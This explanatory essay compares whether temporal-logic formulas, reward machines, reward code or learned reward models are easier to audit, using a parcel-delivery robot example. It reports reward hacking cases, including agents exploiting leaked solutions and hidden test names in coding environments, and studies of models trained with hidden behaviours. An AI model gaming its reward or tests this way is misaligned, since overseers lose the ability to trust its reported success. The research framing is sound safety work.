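# Whether logical objectives are more auditable than reward code or learned reward models

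## Four ways to tell an agent what it is rewarded for

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. When the agent takes an action, its environment moves from one state to another, and the agent receives a number, the reward, computed by the reward function. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to maximize the total reward over a whole run. Most methods also discount later rewards, so they count for a little less than early ones.

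Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines* that someone has to program the reward function even when the agent works in the physical world. The objective, meaning everything that determines how much reward a behaviour earns, can take four forms: a formula in temporal logic, an automaton, ordinary program code, or a model learned from human judgements. Advocates of formulas and automata (together, logical objectives) hold that a reviewer can read them and see what the agent is rewarded for. Critics reply that people misread formulas, that much of the real objective is in software outside the formula, and that reviewers can audit code and learned models too.

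The dispute matters because training optimises the objective as written, whatever its author meant. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns its reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains to a dangerous level. This is usually called reward hacking or specification gaming. It can happen without any malfunction, since the agent is often optimising the objective exactly as specified (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026).

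An example from Skalse and colleagues shows how hard such a flaw can be to judge by eye. A household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room at 1. If the written reward counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the second robot. If the written reward leaves out only the kitchen, no such reversal is possible. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. They prove that if the agent may follow any policy, including partly random ones, two reward functions that rank policies differently are always hackable, unless one of them values every policy the same. This is a strict standard, as they concede, and it leaves open whether a given training run will lead to reward hacking.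 They report that when Pan and colleagues built flawed rewards by hand for nine settings, optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

Auditing an objective is different from auditing what a trained agent has learned to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order while an expert bot showed the way. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took the wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated negative reward. The reward function was correct throughout, so inspecting it in any form would not have revealed the problem.

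### A parcel, a wet floor and a formula

Take a robot that carries a parcel across a building. It must deliver the parcel, and it must never enter a wet area. That English sentence is the intention. Here are four attempts to write it down, any of which may contain a fault. The first is a formula:

(not wet) U delivered

The words "wet" and "delivered" are propositions, yes-or-no statements about the current step. The rest is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. LTL takes the ordinary connectives (not, and, or) and adds operators for time. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, a benchmark for agents that learn from such formulas, explain the three that matter most:

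- F p, "eventually p": p holds at least once, now or later.
- G p, "always p": p holds at every step from now on.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before that one.

The third is the basic one. F q is shorthand for "true U q", and G p for "not F (not p)".

A formula is true or false of a trace, which is a run of the agent reduced to the propositions that hold at each step. If the robot crosses two dry cells and delivers on the third step, the formula is true, because "delivered" holds at step three and "wet" is false at steps one and two. If the second cell is wet, the formula is false. It is also false if the robot stays dry but never delivers, because U requires its right-hand side to become true at some point. Formulas for longer tasks nest this pattern. One in the benchmark requires a robot to stay out of the green zone until it reaches blue or magenta,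 and then to stay out of green until it reaches yellow.

LTL treats time as a sequence of steps. A related logic, signal temporal logic (STL), handles measured quantities and clock time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes both. Each STL proposition is a threshold on a signal, such as "distance to the wall is at least 0.2 metres", and each temporal operator has a time interval, so an author can require delivery within the first 60 seconds. STL can also be used to score a run by how far it satisfies or violates the formula.

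The robot's sensor data doesn't contain "wet" or "delivered", so software called the labelling function has to decide which propositions are true at every step. It maps each state to a set of propositions. For the parcel robot, it might return "wet" when the moisture reading for the robot's cell exceeds 0.3, and "delivered" when the parcel's position matches the address. In the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, the labelling function checks a mobile robot's position against the marked regions, and for a robot arm it uses contact information. The formula is evaluated only on these labels, so it treats two states with the same label as identical, however different they look to a person.

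A formula also doesn't specify reward amounts. A run either satisfies it or doesn't, and someone still has to decide how much reward each result earns. Guo and colleagues deliberately leave that decision to users of their benchmark, which sets the default reward to zero and lets each user supply a scheme.

### Reward machines

A reward machine does specify the amounts of reward. It is a finite automaton with a handful of states. At each step it reads the propositions output by the labelling function, and it gives reward as it moves from one state to the next. Toro Icarte and colleagues draw it as a graph with a condition and a number on every edge. In their running example, an agent fetches coffee and takes it to an office, and the machine gives a reward of 1 if the agent delivers the coffee without first stepping on any decorations.

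The parcel task needs three states. The robot starts in "carrying". "Done" means it has completed the task, and "failed" means it can no longer recover. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) calls such states accepting and rejecting, respectively.

| Current state | Propositions at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
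| carrying | neither wet nor delivered | carrying | 0 |
| carrying | delivered | done | 1 |
| carrying | wet, not delivered | failed | 0 |
| done | any | done | 0 |
| failed | any | failed | 0 |

The machine's states serve as a memory of where the robot has been. This memory is needed because whether the robot should earn a reward for reaching the address depends on its earlier locations, which its current position does not record. During training, the agent therefore uses the state of the environment together with the state of the machine, which allows standard learning algorithms to apply.

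An engineer can draw such a machine directly or generate it from a formula. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) describes the second route for LTL over finite runs, which converts the formula into a deterministic finite automaton and gives a reward of 1 in accepting states and 0 in all others. This scheme attaches the reward to the state, whereas the table above attaches it to the move. If the run continues after delivery, a robot that spends ten steps in "done" receives ten units of reward under the paper's scheme and one under the table. Two reviewers who approved the same formula could therefore be looking at different objectives.

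The name "reward machine" also covers more than tables like this one. Toro Icarte and colleagues call machines that output plain numbers simple reward machines. In their general definition, each state of the machine outputs a whole reward function over raw states and actions, and they note that a machine with a single state can express any reward that depends only on the current step. A general reward machine can therefore contain any amount of ordinary reward code, so it helps a reviewer to know which kind they are reviewing.

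### Reward code

The third version is a short Python program. It adds 10 to the reward for delivery and subtracts 0.5 for each step and 1 for each wet cell the robot enters.

```python
def reward(state, action, nxt):
    r = -0.5                                      # each step
    if nxt.cell != state.cell and nxt.moisture[nxt.cell] > 0.3:
        r -= 1.0                                  # each wet cell entered
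    if nxt.parcel == nxt.address and state.parcel != nxt.address:
        r += 10.0                                 # delivery
    return r
```

The training software calls this function after every action, with the states before (`state`) and after (`nxt`), and adds up the results. Without discounting, a robot that delivers in twelve steps over dry floor earns 10 − 12 × 0.5 = 4.

Numbers of this kind are common. *RLAF* (2025) describes a method that subtracts 0.1 from the reward at each step and adds 10 when the agent completes the task. The method derives its definition of completion from an LTL formula, so the forms do mix in practice.

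This program reads the state directly, without a separate labelling function, and the test for wetness is right beside the penalty for it. The moisture threshold of 0.3 is the same one the labelling function used, but here it is part of the text that anyone reviewing the objective would read. This function handles one step at a time, but a programmer who needs memory can add a variable.

Reward code can score programs as well as robots or physical states. When a language model learns to program, for example, the reward code can be a test suite that runs the model's output and returns 1 if every test passes.

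### A model trained on people's choices

In the fourth version, nobody writes a rule. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent and picked the better one. They could also call the two equal or decline to compare them, and the pairs they declined to compare were left out of the data. For the parcel robot, the clips would show it driving around the building, and people would choose the driving they preferred.

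A neural network, the learned reward model, then has to account for these choices. It takes in what the agent observed and did at one step and puts out a number, written r̂. Adding these numbers over a clip gives the clip a total, and the totals predict which clip a person will choose:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})}}{e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})} + e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 2})}}$$

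If the first clip totals 3 and the second totals 1, the model predicts that people will choose the first about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the network's weights until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The predictions follow the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which Christiano and colleagues liken to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points is used to predict who will win. Because only the gap between totals affects the prediction, adding 5 to the reward of every step changes nothing for clips of equal length. A single score from such a model is therefore meaningless on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device.

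In the 2017 experiments, the agent trained on the network's output while the network kept learning from comparisons of new clips of the agent's behaviour. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare two clips, and runs with human feedback used between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

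*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the use of learned reward models, still calls the pairwise formula the canonical way to build one. The preferences no longer have to come from a person. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a model that handles both images and text supplies them by comparing scenes of a simulated robot arm.

Like the code, a learned reward model reads the state directly, or at least the agent's observations of it. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), the network receives only the agent's observations of the game, not its actions. A parcel-robot version could take in camera frames. A reviewer would find no proposition "wet" and no threshold of 0.3 in it, only weights fitted to people's choices. The contractors who made the choices for Christiano and colleagues had a one- or two-sentence description of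 each task, and in such a system that description may be the only written statement of the intention.

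## What an audit of an objective would have to show

The claim that people can audit an objective may mean at least five things. Roughly from easiest to hardest, they are:

- Scoring: given one trajectory, a reviewer can say what reward it earns.
- Validation: a reviewer can say whether every behaviour that earns a high reward is acceptable.
- Fault-finding: reviewers find planted faults, which are errors that an experimenter has put into an objective on purpose, at a known rate.
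- Coverage: the reviewer has in view everything that sets the reward.
- Reproducibility: an outsider can repeat the audit and reach the same result.

Evidence about scoring is the easiest to collect, and it is weak evidence for the rest.

### From one run to every run

The parcel robot's owner wants it to deliver the parcel and never enter a wet area. Anyone who has learned what U means can score runs against the formula "(not wet) U delivered". But the formula doesn't restrict what happens after delivery, so a robot that hands over the parcel and drives home through a puddle satisfies it. The formula also allows a wet floor at the moment of delivery, because U only requires "not wet" at the steps before. The reward machine has the same two gaps. A reviewer could correctly score a hundred runs that stop at a dry doorstep without noticing either gap. "F delivered and G (not wet)" would be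 closer to the owner's intention.

The reward code has different gaps, which are easy to check with arithmetic once someone has thought of the run that exposes them. A dry route of twelve steps earns 4, while a shortcut of eight steps that crosses one wet cell earns 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, so training favours the shortcut. If the run continues after delivery and the robot can pick the parcel up again, it can move the parcel off the address and back on, gaining 9 for every two steps.

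Validating an objective requires considering every possible run, whereas scoring involves only one. With two propositions, each step has four possible labels, so a twelve-step run has 4¹², or about 16.8 million, possible traces. A reviewer needs either an argument that covers them all or a good way to search for a bad one. The reviewer also has to know what the owner would find acceptable, and the objective doesn't contain that information.

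In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested people on validation. Participants saw a grid-based game of capture the flag and STL constraints on the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether blue would win under every plan that met the constraints, whether blue could lose under some permitted plan, or whether no plan could meet the constraints. Earlier research had asked people whether a single trace satisfied a formula. On average, participants got fewer than half of the validation questions right. Siu and colleagues suggest that some may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan, which shows that blue can win but not that every permitted plan wins.

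A larger experiment on a different subject found a similar gap between understanding a model and catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. People who saw the coefficients of a model with two inputs were best at guessing what it would predict. The test ended with odd apartments, including a one-bedroom with three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. On that apartment, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't.

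The finding held in a second experiment with lower prices. In a later one, the difference almost disappeared when on-screen text pointed out the odd apartments, so the visible detail had probably distracted people from them. The participants were laypeople judging apartment prices, and engineers reading reward functions might do better. Still, reviewers who can calculate the reward an objective gives may not notice when it rewards the wrong thing.

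### Detection and false alarms

We can measure how well reviewers find faults by their detection rate (the share of faulty objectives they flag) and their false-alarm rate (the share of sound objectives they flag). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly treats human monitoring of AI systems as a signal-detection task in which people search for cues to a problem.

In a hypothetical batch of 100 objectives, 20 are faulty. A reviewer flags 40 per cent of the faulty ones and 10 per cent of the sound ones, which gives 8 correct flags and 8 false alarms. The reviewer approves the other 84, of which 12 are faulty. Approval therefore lowers the chance that an objective is faulty only from 20 per cent to about 14 per cent.

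In general, if a share π of objectives is faulty, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, then

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Here are three reviewers working on the same batch:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Objectives approved | Faulty among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 84 | 12 (14%) |
| 80% | 10% | 76 | 4 (5%) |
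| 40% | 40% | 60 | 12 (20%) |

The reviewer in the last row finds as many faults as the one in the first, but does no better than chance at telling faulty objectives from sound ones. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate.

Published audits don't always report both detection and false-alarm rates. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests, and tested whether an automated investigator could find them. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool. A run counted as a success if any of ten guesses was right, so wrong guesses carried no penalty. Because all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the results don't show how often the investigator would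 report one in a model that had none.

### Coverage and reproducibility

To cover the parcel robot's whole objective, an audit has to include the formula, the labelling function with its moisture threshold, the rule that converts a satisfied formula into reward, and the condition that ends a run. Without the end condition, the reviewer can't tell whether the robot could collect extra reward by delivering the same parcel repeatedly.

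*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning run whose developers audited the training environments before launch and continued to audit them during the run by examining the agents' behaviour. They merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. One coding environment had left the correct solution in the project's version history, where an agent could find it. Another revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Someone who had read only the test suites that determined the reward could have found no flaws in them and missed both leaks.

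An audit's reproducibility depends partly on who conducts it. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models attack programming tasks in which a test suite decides whether a solution passes. A task counted as hackable if a patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the reference solution. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of 49 tasks (22.4 per cent) were hackable. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, three runs found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks, an average of 57.8 per cent. The count was stable across runs with the same attacker but more than doubled when the attacker changed. Rajan therefore recommends that an audit reporting a fault rate also name the auditor.

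Rajan also provides per-task results and scripts that others can use to regenerate the numbers. Judgements are harder to reproduce than computations. When one model reviewed 169 suspicious patches from a training set, it marked 60 of them as wrong. A second model, which was not given those verdicts, marked 56 of the same 60 as wrong, plus another 32.

A flag is usually easier to check than an approval. A reviewer who flags an objective can supply a run that exposes the fault, and anyone can replay it. An approval usually comes with nothing to replay, so unless it rests on a proof, checking it means repeating the audit.

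### How to test a claim that people can read something

Interpretability researchers have been arguing about similar claims for a decade. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the term, and asked that every such claim specify a definition. Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, such as whether it provably converges to a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still classifies models using these three terms.

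Simulatability is close to what scoring requires. Decomposability better explains the appeal of a formula, because its propositions have plain names. But decomposability also requires understandable inputs, and a proposition like "wet" is only as clear as the labelling function that defines it. Lipton also denies that any class of model is inherently interpretable, since an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The same is presumably true of a formula several pages long.

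There is no standard way to measure simulatability or decomposability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that measured simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves when one variable moves within an interval.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations into three levels. At the most demanding level, experts do the real task or a close version of it. At the next level, people, often lay people, do a simplified task, which might be predicting a model's output from an explanation and an input, or saying what would have to change for the output to be different. The lowest level involves no people, only a proxy such as the size of a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider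 this level most appropriate once earlier work, such as human studies, has validated the kind of model being evaluated, but they also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

The main rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. Counting the symbols in a formula supports a claim about its length. Asking people to predict the reward for a given run supports a claim about how well they can score runs. To support the claim that logical objectives are easier to audit, a study needs reviewers to look for faults in realistic objectives. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) warns in its title that easier substitutes can mislead.

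Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, go further and value an explanation by how much it improves a decision. Let s be the true state of affairs, a the action someone takes, u(a, s) the payoff and v the available information. The value of the information to an ideal decision-maker is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid v]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

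In an audit, s is whether the objective is faulty and a is whether to approve it. The value of a review that detects 40 per cent of faults depends on how harmful a missed fault is. In the batch of 100, suppose that approving a sound objective is worth 1, approving a faulty one is worth −5, and rejecting either is worth 0. Without a review, approving everything gives 80 − 100 = −20, so the best policy is to reject everything and get 0. Approving only what the reviewer passes gives 72 − 60 = 12. Perfect knowledge would give 80, so the review captures 15 per cent of the possible gain. If approving a faulty objective is worth −7 instead, following the same review gives 72 − 84 = −12. The review is then worthless, because the owner does better by ignoring it and rejecting everything.

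Guo, Ustun and Hullman distinguish this theoretical value from two others. The human-complementary value is the part of the possible gain that people don't achieve when they decide unaided. The behavioural value is the measured change in people's results when they receive the explanation, and it can be negative. They also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

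One of their proofs shows that an explanation computed from information an ideal reasoner already has adds nothing for that reasoner. Such an explanation can therefore help real people only because their reasoning is limited. By the same argument, a formula with its labelling function and a program that gives exactly the same rewards are equally informative in principle. If the formula is easier to audit, the advantage has to show up in how well reviewers work with it in practice.

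In a small demonstration, Guo, Ustun and Hullman had a language model stand in for a human auditor. The auditor used descriptions of another model's internal features to judge whether that model's training data included toxic comments. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but even descriptions of five raised the auditor's accuracy by only about 4 percentage points.

### A fair comparison

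A fair test of the four forms would give reviewers the same tasks and the same planted faults, and vary only the form of the objective. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used this design for their price models. The experimenter would write each intention in plain English, build a correct version in all four forms, and check that they give the same rewards for the same runs. A learned reward model can only match the others approximately, so the experimenter would have to measure how much its rewards differ from theirs.

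The experimenter would then plant faults in the objectives. One fault might permit wet floors after delivery. Another might set the moisture threshold at 3.0 instead of 0.3, so that hardly anything counts as wet. In the program, that number is next to the penalty. In the formula and reward-machine versions, it is in the labelling function, so reviewers must receive that function too and read it within the same time limit. Otherwise, they could quickly approve a one-line formula without checking the threshold. For the learned model, the experimenter would need training comparisons that ignore wet floors, followed by tests to confirm that the network had learned the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues ran a similar check on their models, measuring how often each one showed its planted behaviour.

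Reviewers should also see plenty of sound objectives, and their instructions shouldn't hint that a fault is present. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) shows that the wording can matter a lot, at least when language models do the auditing. When the instructions wrongly asserted a defect, the auditor agreed in 62 per cent of clean cases for one model's work and 83 per cent for another's. Under neutral instructions, it made no allegations in 7,996 clean cases where no earlier agent had raised an alarm.

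A reviewer who flags an objective should have to name a run that exposes the fault, so that lucky guesses don't count. Someone then has to examine the apparent false alarms, because a few may be real faults that the experimenter overlooked. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) includes a category for such cases in its rubric. The controls could follow *CleanScore* (2026), which concerns audits for leaked test questions. Its experimenters leaked 100 randomly chosen items into a model's training data, kept another 100 out, and registered each study before reading the results.

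Such a study would have to be fairly large. If reviewers examine 40 faulty objectives in each form and find 40 per cent of the faults, the 95 per cent margin of error is about plus or minus 15 percentage points. The study would need nearly 400 independent reviews of faulty objectives per form to have the usual 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 40 per cent from one of 50 per cent.

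The experiment would also need several kinds of fault. In *AuditBench*, the investigator's average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2 to 51.3 per cent, depending on how the experimenters trained the model to have the behaviour and to hide it. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge in ordinary training. Planted errors in objectives could be unrepresentative in the same way, so it would help to include some faults that engineers had made by accident.

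## The case for formulas and automata

Advocates of logical objectives usually argue that people can read them. A stronger argument is that software can check a formula or an automaton for a given kind of mistake and either find one or prove that there are none.

### Short, declarative and exact

Reward code spells out how to compute a reward. In a declarative language, the author only states which behaviour deserves one and leaves the bookkeeping to a translator. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, propose formal languages as an alternative to programming languages for writing reward functions. Such languages, they argue, are "compositional, some are declarative", and many make it easy to describe behaviour that extends over time. One of their examples comes from a game inspired by Minecraft, in which the agent must collect wood and iron in any order and use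 a factory afterwards:

F (got_wood and F used_factory) and F (got_iron and F used_factory)

Because the language is compositional, a reader can work out the two halves separately and then combine them. The left half requires the agent to get wood and to use the factory then or later, and the right half requires the same for iron. Together, they mean that the last factory visit can't come before the agent has either material, so the formula gets the order right. A program for the same task would need a variable for each material, code to set the variables and code to clear them between runs.

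The propositions also let a programmer write the objective in suitable terms. Camacho and colleagues note that the raw state may consist of pixels, which are poorly suited to expressing a reward for having wood.

In *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019) used a variant of LTL to train two robots to cook and serve hot dogs. They call the language easy to interpret because it is "very similar to plain English". They argue that engineers who understand what a reward function represents can bring it closer to what they intended, "leading to a lower likelihood of reward hacking". Their formula for grasping an object translates roughly as: eventually reach the goal position with the gripper open, eventually close the gripper, and don't close it before reaching the goal with the gripper open.

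That English sentence describes the task but doesn't give the amount of reward. In the system by Li and colleagues, software converts the formula into an automaton. At each time step, it finds which condition on the edges leading out of the current state the robot comes closest to meeting (or meets by the widest margin), and uses that margin as the reward.

Toro Icarte and colleagues describe reward machines as "exposing reward function structure". They mean exposing it to the learning agent, rather than a human auditor, so that the agent can learn from fewer interactions. Their experiments measure how quickly and how well agents learn.

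More recent work repeats the claim about human readers. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, credit LTL with "mathematical precision and interpretability". Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, call logical specifications "a more intuitive and precise way to define agent behavior". Manganaris and colleagues consider them more expressive and concise than reward functions or demonstrations. Neider and Roy also caution that writing specifications by hand is tedious and error-prone, and that a formula that merely lists the differences between good and bad examples can become too complex to interpret.

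Precision is the easiest of these virtues to defend. Two engineers could argue about whether the owner's rule "never enter a wet area" covers the parcel robot's drive home. The formula "(not wet) U delivered" is unambiguous but wrong, because it prohibits wet areas only until the parcel is delivered. Software can look for a definite mistake like this.

A formula's meaning is exact only once the team has decided whether runs end. Neider and Roy give separate definitions for infinite and finite traces. The formula X p ("next p") is true if p holds at the following step. An engineer who wants the battery to stay charged might write G (X charged). An infinite run can satisfy this, but a finite run can't, because its last step has no following step and X is false there. An agent trained on fixed-length runs would therefore never earn the reward.

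In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious claim about audits. They propose that developers equip AI systems with a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a quantitative bound, showing that the system meets the specification. They argue that safety specifications "can be audited and discussed by outside observers and regulators", much as regulators in other safety-critical industries can challenge a developer's assumptions. They describe learned reward models as "typically not interpretable".

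Dalrymple and colleagues' argument about oversight concerns safety specifications, which they distinguish from reward functions. A reward function can count as a safety specification if the reward is bounded, so that the system can satisfy the specification completely and has no reason to seek more. The parcel robot's reward machine meets this condition because its total reward never exceeds 1. The reward code doesn't, because the robot can keep collecting reward by picking the parcel up and delivering it again. The argument therefore applies better to the reward machine than to the reward code.

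### Questions that software can answer

A formula divides all possible traces into those that satisfy it and those that don't. As Manganaris and colleagues explain, software can translate any LTL formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the satisfying traces. Software can then answer questions about the formula by searching the automaton's graph.

The simplest question is satisfiability: does any trace satisfy the formula? For finite runs, the software proceeds like this:

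1. It translates the formula into an automaton.
2. From the starting state, it follows every possible label, meaning every combination of true and false propositions, and records each new state it reaches.
3. If it reaches an accepting state, the labels along the path form a satisfying trace. If it runs out of new states first, no such trace exists.

For infinite runs, the software has to find a reachable loop that the automaton accepts. The search would immediately show that no finite run satisfies G (X charged). A reviewer can also check for the opposite mistake, a formula that every trace satisfies, by testing whether its negation is satisfiable. This mistake can easily occur when software learns a formula only from examples of good behaviour, because the shortest formula that fits them is "true", as Neider and Roy point out.

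Li and colleagues combine the task formula with a knowledge base, a set of formulas for facts and standing rules. One rule, for example, is that a gripper can't be open and closed at once. Software can then check whether the task is possible given the knowledge base. In one of their examples, adding the knowledge base removed an automaton edge that the robot could have taken only if its gripper were both open and closed. Engineers can reuse the same knowledge base for many tasks.

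A formula A is contained in a formula B if every trace that satisfies A also satisfies B. To test this, software checks whether "A and not B" is satisfiable. If it is, the search returns a trace that serves as a counterexample. If it isn't, containment holds for traces of every length.

Two formulas are equivalent if each is contained in the other. For example, these look different but permit exactly the same traces:

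F delivered and G (not wet)

(not wet) U (delivered and G (not wet))

A reviewer who has approved one formula or automaton can accept another without reading it if a check shows that the two are equivalent. This is useful when an engineer rewrites an objective to speed up training and says its meaning is unchanged.

Reviewers can compare simple reward machines, which output numbers, in the same way. Software runs two machines on the same labels and looks for a step where their rewards differ. For example, one version of the parcel objective gives a reward of 1 for the move into "done", and another gives 1 for every step spent there. Comparing formulas would not distinguish the two versions, but comparing the machines would produce a run in which the robot delivers the parcel and waits for one step, for a total reward of 1 under the first version and 2 under the second.

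Software can also search a simple reward machine for a loop of moves whose total reward is positive. The second scheme has such a loop, from "done" back to "done", where an agent could collect reward indefinitely if runs have no time limit.

These checks lose much of their power with general reward machines, because comparing two of those may mean comparing arbitrary reward code.

### The parcel formula in a solver

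Suppose that a reviewer wants to know whether "(not wet) U delivered" keeps the robot off wet floors altogether. The stricter rule is G (not wet), and its negation is F wet. The reviewer therefore asks a solver for a trace that satisfies

(not wet) U delivered and F wet

The solver tracks two automata at once. One belongs to the parcel formula and has the states "carrying", "done" and "failed". The other records whether the robot has touched a wet floor, and its states are "dry so far" and "has been wet". The search starts from "carrying, dry so far", and these are the moves that matter:

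| Current pair | Propositions at this step | Next pair |
|---|---|---|
| carrying, dry so far | neither | carrying, dry so far |
| carrying, dry so far | wet only | failed, has been wet |
| carrying, dry so far | delivered only | done, dry so far |
| carrying, dry so far | wet and delivered | done, has been wet |
| done, dry so far | not wet | done, dry so far |
| done, dry so far | wet | done, has been wet |

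The solver searches for the state "done, has been wet", in which the robot has satisfied the formula but broken the stricter rule. The fourth row reaches that state in one step, so the shortest counterexample is the robot delivering the parcel while standing on a wet floor.

The owner may reply that the floor at the address is always dry. The reviewer then adds the formula "(not delivered) U (delivered and not wet)", which is true when the first delivery takes place on a dry floor, and repeats the query. The solver now returns a two-step run in which the robot delivers the parcel on a dry floor and then drives through a wet area.

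There are only six pairs of states, of which the robot can reach four, so the solver doesn't need to examine the millions of possible traces one by one. Its answer covers runs of every length. It also makes the reviewer's judgement easier, because they only have to decide whether one particular run is acceptable instead of imagining every run that the formula permits.

But the solver found the drive through the wet area only because the reviewer asked about G (not wet). If nobody had thought to ask what happens after delivery, the solver would have had no second property to compare the formula with, and a satisfiability check would have correctly shown that the robot can do the task.

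A library of standing rules, like the knowledge base in Li and colleagues' system, would reduce this problem, since engineers could write "never wet" once and check every new task against it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them or generate cases in which two candidates differ. If one engineer writes "(not wet) U delivered" and another writes "F delivered and G (not wet)", an equivalence check produces the drive home through the puddle without anyone having to think of it in advance, and the owner can say which engineer was right.

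This check works only where the candidates disagree. If both engineers forget that the robot must keep the parcel upright, the check finds no difference. A reviewer can't even ask about that requirement unless one of the propositions describes the parcel's orientation. If the labelling function has the wrong threshold for "wet", every answer from the solver depends on that mistake.

### How hard the questions are

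These searches take little computation for automata. If two deterministic automata have n and m states, the solver examines at most n × m pairs of states, so checking whether two 100-state machines are equivalent involves at most 10,000 pairs. The number of labels can be a bigger problem, because it doubles with each added proposition and passes a million at 20 propositions. Practical tools avoid listing every label by handling many together, as the table above does with "not wet".

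Formulas are harder to check. A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in 1985 that LTL satisfiability is PSPACE-complete. This means an algorithm can solve it using memory that grows polynomially with the formula's length, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Containment and equivalence of LTL formulas are equally hard, since both reduce to satisfiability.

Turning a formula into a deterministic automaton can take even more computation. Camacho and colleagues give the worst case as doubly exponential. A bound of 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 256 when n is 3 and about 4.3 billion when n is 5. They add that translation tools work well in practice, and the parcel formula needs only three states. Still, a short formula can have a very large automaton, so the form easiest for people to read may take software a lot of computation to check.

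Under Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. For example, suppose a reward function first runs some other program P and then, if P finishes, gives a reward of 1 for entering a wet cell. A tool that could always tell whether a reward function ever rewards entering wet cells could also tell whether P finishes, which would solve the halting problem that Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

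Rice's theorem rules out a tool that works on every program, but not tools that work on particular ones. The parcel robot's reward function has no loops and always finishes, so the theorem doesn't prevent us from analysing it. The same holds for any language that restricts programs enough. LTL's advantage comes from such a restriction, since an LTL formula can't run another program or count without limit.

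Neural networks fall in between. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to check whether a network built from ReLUs, a common and simple type of unit, satisfies a constraint on its inputs and outputs.

| Form of the objective | Question | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic automaton | Do two automata accept the same traces? | Polynomial time in the number of states |
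| Neural network of ReLUs | Can an input in a given range produce a forbidden output? | NP-complete |
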